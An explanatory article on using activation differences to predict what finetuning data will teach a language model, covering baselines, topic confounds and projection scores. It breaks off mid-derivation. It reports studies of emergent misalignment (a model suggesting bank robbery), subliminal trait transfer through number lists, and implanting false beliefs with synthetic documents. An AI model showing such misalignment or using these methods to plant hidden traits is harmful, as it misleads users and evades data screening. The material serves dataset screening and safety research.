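# Activation Differences as a Way to Find Out What Finetuning Data Teach a Model

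## What training data can teach and how activations record it

Finetuning is further training of a language model that can already produce text. Developers use it to give a general model a skill, a tone or a body of knowledge. The datasets are often small enough for a person to read, or at least to sample, but reading them does not always reveal what the model will learn. Researchers can also run text through the model, record the numbers it computes while processing the text (its activations), average them, and subtract the average for some baseline. Depending on the baseline, the result is a rough record of what sets the data apart or of what training changed.

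### Finetuning on responses and on preferences

In supervised finetuning, each example is a prompt with a response to imitate. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens of the example response become more probable. The quantity it pushes down is

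$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{average of } \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of this sum, so the model learns to answer, rather than ask questions, in the style of the data. The dataset can be small. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained models with a single pass through 5,900 pieces of wrong advice about careers, cars or education.

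Each datapoint in preference training holds a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. A method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describe the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Twenty language models supplied candidate responses and GPT-4o graded them. The top response became the accepted one, and a random pick from the rest became the rejected one. The pairs teach the model whatever the accepted responses tend to have and the rejected ones tend to lack, though nobody wrote down what it should learn. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the successor family, describes a strong contrast between accepted and rejected responses as critical for any gain from DPO.

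Both kinds of training can change every weight, or they can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. A 4,000-by-4,000 weight matrix has 16 million entries. LoRA at rank 8 adds the product of a 4,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,000 matrix, so it trains only 64,000 numbers. Much of the research on unexpected traits uses LoRA.

### What a reader of the data can miss

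Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after finetuning on narrowly bad data, such as bad medical advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then finetuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time. Models trained on wrong answers gave malicious or unethical replies to unrelated questions. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers had no such effect. A doctor or a software filter would spot the errors in the health data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tried two automatic harm filters on bad medical and financial advice, and the filters flagged 76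 to 99% of it. But recognising the data as bad medical advice is not enough to predict bad behaviour outside medicine.

Knowing that training data are harmful also doesn't tell us how much misalignment they will cause, or which rows will cause it. In one experiment by Paulo and colleagues, a safety classifier had marked all the training examples as harmful, and about 45% of the finetuned model's answers were misaligned. Removing the 20% of the data estimated to matter most lowered this to about 40%, while removing the 20% estimated to matter least raised it to almost 55%. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) deleted a quarter of the bad medical rows from a training mixture, with little measurable effect. Replacing the same rows with correct answers cut misalignment by about a third. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when bad advice was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat,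 five of the six models showed negligible emergent misalignment.

Subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from outputs with no apparent connection to it, is even harder to spot by reading the data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) put "You love cats." into a teacher model's instructions, asked it to continue lists of numbers, removed anything that referred to the trait, and finetuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the results. When asked for its favourite animal, such a student tends to name cats, a transfer that Blank and colleagues trace mainly to a single shift in the activations. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's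 number lists from those of a model without the trait. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A better classifier might score higher, since there must be some signal for the student to pick up, but a person reading the numbers will not. The effect also varies between models. A student built on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for a control student, whereas Ministral 8B hardly changed for any trait. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher occurred in only one of four models.

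False-fact training data have a different limitation: they don't show whether the model will merely repeat a false claim or also reason with it. The usual technique is synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that all take the claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000. One of Slocum and colleagues' claims, which anyone who bakes would notice, was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. They asked the finetuned model for smart-oven code, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answer fitted. Most of their implanted facts carried over into tasks of this sort, but blatant falsehoods,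 such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up poorly when the model was challenged.

Finetuning on a harmless-looking false fact can also misalign a model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 recent events, reversed the outcome of each, and finetuned the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 on answers that asserted the reversed version. Their filters flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, yet the finetuned models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They did so more often when a classifier on their activations still scored the true statement well above the implanted one. Across facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, with one outlier left out, and 0.77 on another. For 11 of the 12 facts, data written under a bare instruction to assert the falsehood misaligned the model more than data written around a coherent world in which it was true. Twelve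 facts in one model make a small sample, but the result suggests that screening data for harmful content can miss data that causes misalignment.

### Activations, directions and projections

A transformer, the design behind current language models, turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which uses it to compute an update and adds that update to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. The activation that the methods here record is the vector's value at a given token after a given layer. To get a single vector for a whole response, researchers average the activations over the response's tokens.

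A direction is a vector treated as an arrow: where it points matters, and its length does not. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Sycophantic responses average (4, 1, 2) and plain ones (1, 1, −2). The mean activation difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the trait direction **d** = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Now take a training response whose activation is (2, 5, 1). Its projection on **d** is the dot product

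$$0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0,$$

which says how far the activation lies along the direction. Its cosine similarity with **d** is the projection divided by the activation's own length, 2.0 / √30, or about 0.37. Double every number in the activation and the projection doubles to 4.0, while the cosine stays at 0.37. So projection keeps track of strength, and cosine similarity only of agreement in direction.

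The projection of 2.0 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the untrained model's own answer to the same prompt has activation (1, 5, 1), with projection 1.4. The projection difference is then 0.6. Subtracting one activation from the other leaves (1, 0, 0), which removes the large 5 that might reflect a topic both answers share. A baseline is meant to remove such shared features, and a badly chosen one leaves in the difference things unrelated to the trait.

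### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Several quite different procedures go by names like "activation difference". They all subtract one average from another, but they hold different things fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What differs | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data against baseline | One model, before training | The dataset's text or responses, against baseline text or responses | The dataset and the original model's weights | Which traits does the data show more strongly than the baseline, so that training might strengthen them? |
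| Accepted against rejected | One model and one prompt | The two responses in a preference pair | The pairs and the weights of one checkpoint (a saved state of the model), normally the one before preference training | Which way does this pair push the model? |
| Original against finetuned | The text | The model | The weights of both models and some text, but no training data | What did training change? |

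Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the usual form of the data-against-baseline comparison. For a prompt *x*, a training response *y* and the model's own response *y′*, the score on a trait direction **v** is

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\,[\,\mathbf{a}(x, y) - \mathbf{a}(x, y')\,],$$

where **a** is the activation. This is the projection difference of the toy example. It requires the model to write an answer to every prompt in the dataset, which takes time. Dropping *y′* saves that work, but, as Kowal and colleagues point out, the score will then be high for examples that resemble what the model already writes, and training on those changes little.

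In a preference pair, the rejected response serves as the baseline *y′*. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that in pretrained models, before any preference training, the activations of chosen and rejected responses mostly overlap but have different averages. This difference disappears when the labels are shuffled. Xiao and Aranguri use such differences to trace a learned behaviour back to the pairs that taught it. They generate a response with the model after DPO, then feed the text to the earlier checkpoint and measure its activations there, so both sides of the subtraction come from the same model. In their tests, this worked better than taking the new response's activations from the later model.

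The original-against-finetuned comparison really does subtract one model from another. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) defines the difference at layer ℓ and token position *j* as

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\ell,j} = \mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j},$$

with **h** for the activation in the finetuned and the original model. Both models process the same tokens, so whatever is left comes from training. The text need not resemble the training data, and the paper's Activation Difference Lens reads the training domain from differences on random web pages. The price is that someone must already have trained the model. The other two comparisons can be made before training, but all they offer is a forecast. Success with one kind therefore says little about another. A trait may be plain in the difference between two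 models without having been visible in the original model's activations on the training text, and number lists from a cat-loving teacher are the obvious case to worry about.

### The assumption behind the subtraction

Reading a trait off any of these differences requires assuming that many traits correspond to roughly linear directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes this as the projection onto a direction rising steadily with the presence of the property. Subtraction can't test this assumption, because any two sets of texts have somewhat different average activations and so always produce a vector, whether or not it represents anything.

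The general claim is called the "linear representation hypothesis", and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong and a weak version of it in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, has counterexamples. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the average over a whole week would fall near the centre, which represents no day. The weak version, that some features are linear, is nearly impossible to refute, but for the same reason it gives little support for any particular use. Finding a direction that works for one trait at one layer of one model doesn't show that the same will hold for other traits, layers or models. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how it is defined. In a small network that had learned the board game Othello, linear classifiers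 were only 62 to 75% correct at telling black pieces from white, but reached 99% when researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead. Lee and colleagues also find that a large share of the literature invokes the hypothesis only to justify linear tools, without testing it.

There is some causal evidence for behaviours, which is stronger than a clear separation between averages. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, computed mean differences for behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty in small reasoning models. Adding a difference to the activations on 50 new tasks made the behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made the behaviour less frequent. Xiao and Aranguri treat linearity as a regularity with empirical support, not as a law. They also tested their cosine scores by changing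 the top-ranked training pairs and retraining the model from the earlier checkpoint, which reduced the behaviour.

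## Choosing what to compare and computing the difference

All three comparisons use the same short formula. Take a set of examples $D_+$ and a baseline set $D_-$, and write $\mathbf{a}(p)$ for the activation of example *p* at one layer. The mean activation difference is

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+}\mathbf{a}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{q \in D_-}\mathbf{a}(q).$$

Venhoff and colleagues use it in this form for reasoning behaviours and call it by its usual name, "difference of means". If $D_+$ holds examples of a known trait, the result is a trait direction. If $D_+$ is a whole finetuning dataset, the result describes how that dataset differs from the baseline, and nobody needs to know in advance what to look for. A comparison of two models uses one average from each. The vector's meaning depends on the examples, tokens, layer and baseline used to compute it.

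### From text to a vector

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the examples for each side and put them in the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.
2. Run the model on each text. It generates nothing at this stage. The text is fixed, and a single pass gives the activation of every token at every layer.
3. Keep the activations at the chosen tokens and layer.
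4. Average over the tokens of each example, then over the examples on each side.
5. Subtract the baseline's average.

Averaging first over the tokens in each response and then over the responses gives every response the same weight. Pooling all the tokens at once would give a 500-token response ten times the weight of a 50-token one, so a few long responses could dominate the result.

The sets don't need to be large. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sentence pairs per concept. Random differences between examples average out, and using four times as many examples halves what remains of them. But anything that all the examples have in common stays at full size however many there are, so a larger dataset doesn't fix a bad baseline.

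Many datasets consist of pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) defines each item as a prompt with one positive and one negative response. Subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives exactly the same vector as subtracting the two averages. Pairing balances the topics because every prompt occurs once on each side. Pairs whose activations lie far apart count for more in the average, but this seems to have little effect on its direction. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which contrasts correct and wrong answers, scaling every pair's difference to the same length before averaging barely changed the direction of the average.

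When they have no matched counterexamples, Venhoff and colleagues subtract the average of the full dataset, which includes the examples that show the behaviour. This looks like a mistake, but it costs only length. If a fraction *p* of equally weighted examples shows the behaviour, then

$$\text{mean}(D_+) - \text{mean}(\text{all}) = (1-p)\,[\,\text{mean}(D_+) - \text{mean}(\text{rest})\,].$$

With *p* = 0.3 the vector is 30% shorter and points the same way.

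### Which tokens and which layer

A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a model is given two responses to the same prompt, the difference between its activations at the last prompt token is exactly zero, because the text up to that point is identical. The natural way to compare responses is to average activations over each response's tokens. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) does this with learned features instead of raw activations. The last prompt token is suitable when the prompts or the models differ. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) takes all its steering vectors from that token at one fixed layer.

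If the average includes the prompt's tokens, it also reflects what users ask about, even though training usually leaves those tokens out of the loss. Excluding them doesn't remove the topic, because the response's activations also carry information about the prompt.

How well a direction steers a model can depend heavily on the token position it is taken from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model two sets of prompts, one of which began with an instruction such as to personify someone afraid of marriage. They extracted directions from each of the four template tokens at the end of every prompt. With the marker that opens the assistant's header, they could steer the model towards 74.5% of the fears they tried. With the marker that closes the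 header, two tokens later, they managed 10.3%. For moods, the closing marker did better, with 99.0% against 72.5%, so neither token is the right one in general. These figures come from a supervised method of finding the direction, but Davarmanesh and colleagues report a similar trend for difference of means. Choosing, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attended most to the added instruction raised the average over five kinds of concept to 78.2%, from 61.3% for the best fixed token.

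Averaging over many tokens is less fragile than using a single token. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, for vectors representing a language, averaging over all tokens works better than using the last token, and suggests that the last token is too sensitive to position and punctuation. Indexing errors are also common. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a fixed token index frequently landed on padding or the end-of-sequence marker, and the fix was to search for the closing bracket of the chosen answer. Chat templates also vary in length between models, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out, so a position that works in one model may hold a different token in another.

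Averaging over a whole response dilutes a trait that occupies only part of it. If 20 of 400 tokens express the trait and the others are unaffected, the difference shrinks to 5% of its size on those 20 tokens. To avoid this, Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the passages where a behaviour occurs. They averaged over up to ten tokens per passage, starting from the token just before it, to capture the point at which the model turns to the behaviour. This requires knowing what the behaviour is, so averaging over the whole response is the safer default for a dataset with an unknown trait.

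The choice of layer also matters, because activations in early layers mostly reflect which word is present, so a difference there can amount to a difference in vocabulary. Venhoff and colleagues computed a candidate vector at every layer and used gradients to estimate how much adding it would change the model's next-token predictions. They excluded early layers whose vectors were too close to the embeddings of individual tokens, then chose the layer with the highest estimate. This was layer 12 for all four behaviours in their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and layer 24 or 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

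Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues offer a way to choose a layer without training a classifier at each one. They measure how many directions the activations effectively spread over, and found that this number rises and falls across layers with how well a classifier can separate the concept. The correlations reached 0.96, and the calculation took under 30 seconds on one GPU. The correlation was as low as 0.07 in one model on a set of posts about depression, where classifiers did little better than chance at every layer, so there was hardly any variation to predict. Looking for the longest difference is not a good shortcut, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between the size of the mean difference and the quality of steering.

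### Why a raw average is a poor direction

The average activation on a single dataset, with nothing subtracted, does not work as the direction because a model's activations on any text tend to share a large offset. They are scattered around a point far from zero, a property known as anisotropy.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wrote each activation in a dataset as

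$$\mathbf{x}_i = \alpha_i\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{v}_i,$$

where **f** is the behaviour that the dataset displays, α is its strength in this example, **b** is the offset common to all text, and **v** is whatever is peculiar to the example. If the **v** terms are independent and centred on zero, they vanish from a large average, which leaves α**f** + **b**. Suppose the offset has length 10, and two unrelated traits have length 1 and lie at right angles to it and to each other. The raw averages for the two traits then have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other, and each has a cosine of only 0.10 with its own trait.

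Jorgensen and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 XL. They had GPT-3.5 write 200 stories in each of three genres: fantasy, science fiction and sport. They averaged GPT-2 XL's layer 29 activations for each genre and looked up which words in the model's vocabulary lay closest to each average. For all three genres, the top five were "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". They then estimated **b** by averaging the activations on a sample of ordinary web text, and subtracted it from each genre's average. After the subtraction, the closest words included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, "humankind" and "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sport.

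The one-dataset recipe, called mean-centring, comes from the 2023 paper. It averages activations over the dataset and subtracts their average over a broad corpus. The corpus sample can be small, and the paper used 200 short texts from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Earlier methods needed an opposite for the behaviour, such as "hate" for "love", which is hard to find for something like a fantasy story.

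Most of the paper's tests are steering tests. In one, GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments while the researchers added a vector made from affectionate paragraphs. The centred vector produced less toxic and more positive text than the uncentred one, and also did better than a vector made from the words "love" and "hate". A vector made from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more cheerful, so the choice of dataset did affect the output. Another test used vectors that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, centring at layer 15 raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of that gain came from country capitals and English-to-French translation.

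Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J, and the size of the offset did not seem to explain where it helped. The two Llama-2 models also had an offset, but it was much smaller than in GPT-J. All these models are old and small by current standards, and none of these experiments used a centred vector to forecast what finetuning would do. There is still a strong case for subtracting *some* baseline, because doing so takes almost no computation and removes an offset unrelated to the data.

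The weak point is the assumption about **v**. Averaging removes details peculiar to one example, but if every example in a dataset is about medicine, that topic remains in the average along with the trait. Subtracting the mean of a broad corpus doesn't remove the topic either, because most of the corpus is about something else. Mean-centring therefore recovers everything that the dataset's examples share and the corpus lacks.

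### Four baselines compared

| Baseline | What cancels | What stays besides the trait | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a broad corpus | The common offset | Topic, format, style, length | Any sample of general text |
| Opposite-trait responses | The offset, and the topic if the prompts match | Whatever is special about the opposite | Responses that show the opposite |
| Topic-matched neutral text | The offset and the topic | Differences in style between the two sources | Neutral text, and a correct guess at what the topic is |
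| The model's own responses to the same prompts | The offset, the prompt's topic and the model's usual manner | Every other way in which the data depart from the model's habits | One generated response per prompt |

An opposite-trait baseline gives a strong contrast, but it measures the distance between two extremes, so a dataset of ordinary polite answers would look sycophantic next to a baseline of insults. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues show a related problem with positive and negative sentiment in a small Gemma model. Their positive-minus-negative vector had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but 0.16 on negative ones, while the reversed vector did well on negative prompts and poorly on positive ones. Neither could steer towards emotional content in general. To do that, they propose averaging both extremes and subtracting neutral sentences, but they don't include this variant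 in their sentiment comparison.

Neutral baselines also have a weakness, because subtracting them leaves in whatever the target shares with its rivals. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) builds vectors for two ethical frameworks, one of them Kantian, by subtracting activations on neutral text. Both vectors can then contain a common component, presumably moral talk in general. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels both this component and the neutral text, since (K − N) − (U − N) = K − U, where K, U and N are the activations on Kantian text, the other framework's text and neutral text. A neutral baseline is therefore suitable for detecting moral reasoning in general, but a rival framework is a better baseline for detecting Kantian reasoning specifically.

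A baseline can also match the dataset's topic too closely. For a dataset of bad medical advice, the obvious baseline is correct medical advice, and the difference that remains should mostly reflect the errors. But if the concern is that the dataset will make a model bring up medicine everywhere, subtracting this baseline removes the medical signal we are looking for.

The projection difference uses the model's own responses as the baseline, which avoids the need to guess the topic. However, the result also reflects differences between the writers. If GPT-4o wrote the training responses and a small Llama model writes the baseline, the difference will contain GPT-4o's phrasing, formatting and typical length. Finetuning on those responses would teach the Llama model GPT-4o's style, so the style belongs in a description of what the dataset may teach, but not in a vector meant to represent sycophancy.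 Similarly, it is correct to report that a dataset is about medicine, but including that topic in a trait direction is a serious error.

### When the topic outweighs the trait

An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how large the error can be. Axis 1 is the trait, sycophancy, and axis 2 is the topic, with medical text at the high end. The average activation is (0.4, 5.0) for a dataset of mildly sycophantic medical answers, (0.0, 2.0) for general chat, and (0.0, 4.9) for plain medical answers.

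| Vector | Value | Cosine with the trait axis |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dataset average | (0.4, 5.0) | 0.08 |
| Dataset minus general chat | (0.4, 3.0) | 0.13 |
| Dataset minus topic-matched text | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.97 |

The trait component is 0.4 in every row. Subtracting general chat removes the offset but hardly improves the direction, because the topic component is still more than seven times as large as the trait component.

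We can also use the second vector as a "sycophancy direction" and score two new texts by their projections onto it, measured from the general-chat average. A medical answer with no sycophancy, at (0, 2.9), scores 2.87, while a very sycophantic answer about films, at (1.0, 0), scores 0.13. The ranking is wrong, and the medical answer's score is more than 20 times higher. With the topic-matched vector, the film answer scores 0.97 and the medical one 0.70. This order is right, but the medical answer still scores high because the direction's small topic component is multiplied by the text's large one.

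Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately produced this error. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as dog training or fishing, and grouped the instructions into five topic clusters by their activations. They then built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single cluster. Their baseline was the "grand mean", the average of all the concepts' averages, which serves the same purpose as the broad corpus in the 2023 recipe. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on concept expression, instruction following and fluency, and the score combines the three.

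The grand-mean vector scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed mix, a fall of 46%. The skewed-mix vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. The examples here consistently point in the wrong direction, whereas *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces unreliability mainly to examples that point in inconsistent directions.

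If someone knows the topic direction **u**, a unit vector, the repair is easy. Subtract the part of the difference **δ** that lies along it:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}' = \boldsymbol{\delta} - \mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{u}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}).$$

In the invented example, this turns (0.4, 3.0) into (0.4, 0), which lies along the trait axis. Xenos and colleagues call this version the oracle because it needs topic labels that are not normally available. It scored 0.583 on the skewed data, slightly higher than the uncorrected vector scored on the balanced data. The topic component therefore caused the damage, rather than some other defect of the skewed set.

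Their proposed correction, contrastive projection, needs concept labels but no topic labels. It assumes that a nuisance such as topic also varies within the other concepts' examples, whereas the target concept mostly doesn't. For any direction, they compute the mean squared projection of the target's centred activations and subtract *r* times the average of that quantity over the other concepts. They keep the *k* directions with the highest values and discard the part of **δ** outside them. The resulting vector scored 0.543 on the skewed data, closing about 86% of the gap between the uncorrected vector and the oracle. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071.

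The weight *r* can change which direction the method keeps. Suppose that in the invented example the mean squared projections along the topic axis are 10 for the target and 4 for the other concepts, and along the trait axis 0.5 and 0.1. With *r* = 1, the topic axis scores 6 and the trait axis 0.4, so a method that keeps only one direction keeps the topic axis. With *r* = 3, the scores are −2 and 0.2, so it keeps the trait axis. In their main experiments, Xenos and colleagues chose *k* and *r* for each concept according to how well the vector steered. Someone examining a dataset for an unknown trait can't do this, because they have no steering score to tune on. A fixed setting of *k* = 32 and *r* = 1 still beat every rival steering method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, though on AxBench it scored 0.14 to 0.19 points lower than the tuned version.

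They would also need other concepts to compare with. On a separate set of 20 concepts, 5 to 10 others gave most of the benefit, and 50 did worse than 20. These could come from unrelated datasets, as long as their examples vary along the same nuisance. If none of them involves medicine, the projection cannot identify medicine as a nuisance.

The skew experiment is small, was run by the people who propose the correction, and measures steering rather than the scoring of training data. But the skew follows from simple arithmetic and can occur without a planted topic. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that an ordinary difference-of-means vector pushed a model's output towards various unrelated topics. Finetuning datasets are often far more uniform than 90%. Each of the bad-advice sets, for instance, covers a single field.

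A simple check is to compute the difference twice, once against general text and once against text on the same topic, and compare the two vectors. This doesn't require knowing where the trait axis lies. In the invented example, the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.37, which is low enough to mean that the direction depends largely on the choice of baseline. The vector from general text therefore shouldn't yet be named after a trait.

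## Scoring a dataset for a known trait before training

Checking a dataset for a known trait, such as sycophancy, is easier than looking for unknown ones. A developer can prompt the model to write sycophantic and plain answers, then subtract the average activations of the plain answers from those of the sycophantic ones to get a trait direction. Projecting the activations of the dataset's responses onto that direction gives every example a score before training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and several later papers restate, test or build on it.

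### Making a trait direction to order

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the recipe as follows.

1. Write two kinds of instruction, one that elicits the trait (be evil) and one that suppresses it (be harmless).
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues crossed 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait.
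3. Have an LLM judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended behaviour and for whether it is coherent. Keep only the answers that pass on both.
4. Compute the mean activation difference between the two sets of kept answers at one layer.

Step 3 is needed because models often ignore the instruction. Ordinary helpful answers among the "evil" ones would only shorten the vector, but refusals would do more damage by adding a refusal component to it. Filtering with the judge can also bias the vector towards a topic. If the model follows the instruction mostly on questions about revenge, the remaining evil answers will be mostly about revenge while the harmless ones cover every topic, so the vector will partly represent revenge. Checking that the remaining answers on each side cover the same questions is therefore useful.

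The approach works only if the direction exists in the model before finetuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Because a model doesn't follow instructions at this stage, they replaced the instruction with a description of a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. They could extract working directions after 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The evil direction reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the humour direction had barely emerged by the end of the run.

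Directions from these early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, so later training had not replaced them with unrelated ones. The result largely held in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that directions for evil from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

A vector that steers a model towards a trait may not rank training data sensibly for that trait. The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction for the same trait at the end of pretraining. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 share 9% of their squared length, so they could rank the same training examples very differently even though both steer the model towards the trait.

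The prompts also determine which version of a trait the direction represents. The answers used to make the evil vector often involved harm as a means to an end but rarely harm in the name of an ideal, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute partly to their questions. A dataset that teaches ideological cruelty might therefore score lower on such a vector than it should. The style of the text seems to matter less. Vectors made from character descriptions, dialogues and narrated stories raised the evil score by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points on average, from 1.6 without steering.

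### Projection difference and the vector filter

The projection difference, **v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y′*)], scores a training response *y* relative to the untrained model's answer *y′* to the same prompt *x*. Kowal and colleagues use the name "vector filter" for the score without *y′*, **v** · **a**(*x*, *y*), which takes less compute.

The two can disagree about which example matters most. Here are three invented training examples, scored on a sycophancy direction.

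| Training response | Vector filter | Projection of the model's own answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm praise for a user's poem | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong sum | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| A recipe, with no comment on the user | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The vector filter ranks the poem example first by a wide margin. But the model already responds to poems with gushing praise, so training on this example would change it little. The projection difference ranks the example with the wrong sum first, which shows behavior the model doesn't have yet.

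The projection difference takes extra computing time, and it is also noisy because *y′* is one random sample. If the model's sampled answer to the sum had had a projection of 0.5, the score would have been 0.9. This noise averages out over a whole dataset but can still change the ranking of individual rows. Sampling several answers per prompt would reduce the noise but take proportionally more computing time.

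The score for a whole dataset is the average of its rows' scores. Because the dot product is linear, this average projection difference equals the projection onto **v** of the mean activation difference between the dataset and the model's own responses. The average can hide a few harmful rows. A thousand rows have a mean of 0.1 if 20 score 5.0 and the rest score zero, or if every row scores 0.1, so the highest scores should be checked too. Converting a mean of 0.1 at one layer of one model into a rate of sycophantic answers also requires measurements of that model's behavior after training on other datasets.

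### From influence functions to a dot product

Why should a dot product forecast the effect of training at all? Kowal and colleagues derive it from influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let *θ* be the weights, *L(z)* the loss on example *z*, and *H* the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Giving *z* a little extra weight *ε* moves the best weights at the rate

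$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The effect on any quantity we care about is this rate multiplied by that quantity's own gradient. The usual choice is the loss on one test answer, but Kowal and colleagues object that this favours training examples that share words with the test answer. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss with the test text's projection on a trait direction, **v** · **a**(*x*_test), and gives the score

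$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big[\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x_{\text{test}})\big]^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

To simplify this, let *J* be the matrix of how the activation on a text changes with each weight, and let **g** be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Three approximations then give the projection difference.

**Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix.** This treats all directions in weight space as equally easy to move in, and leaves

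$$I(z) \approx -\,\mathbf{v}^{\top} J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\,\mathbf{g}.$$

This approximation replaces the cross-input kernel, *M* = *J*_test *J*_train^⊤, with the identity matrix. The kernel describes how an update that moves the activation on the training text also moves the activation on the test text. Setting it to the identity assumes that both activations move by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the two texts are about. The formula then no longer depends on the test text and reduces to −**v** · **g**.

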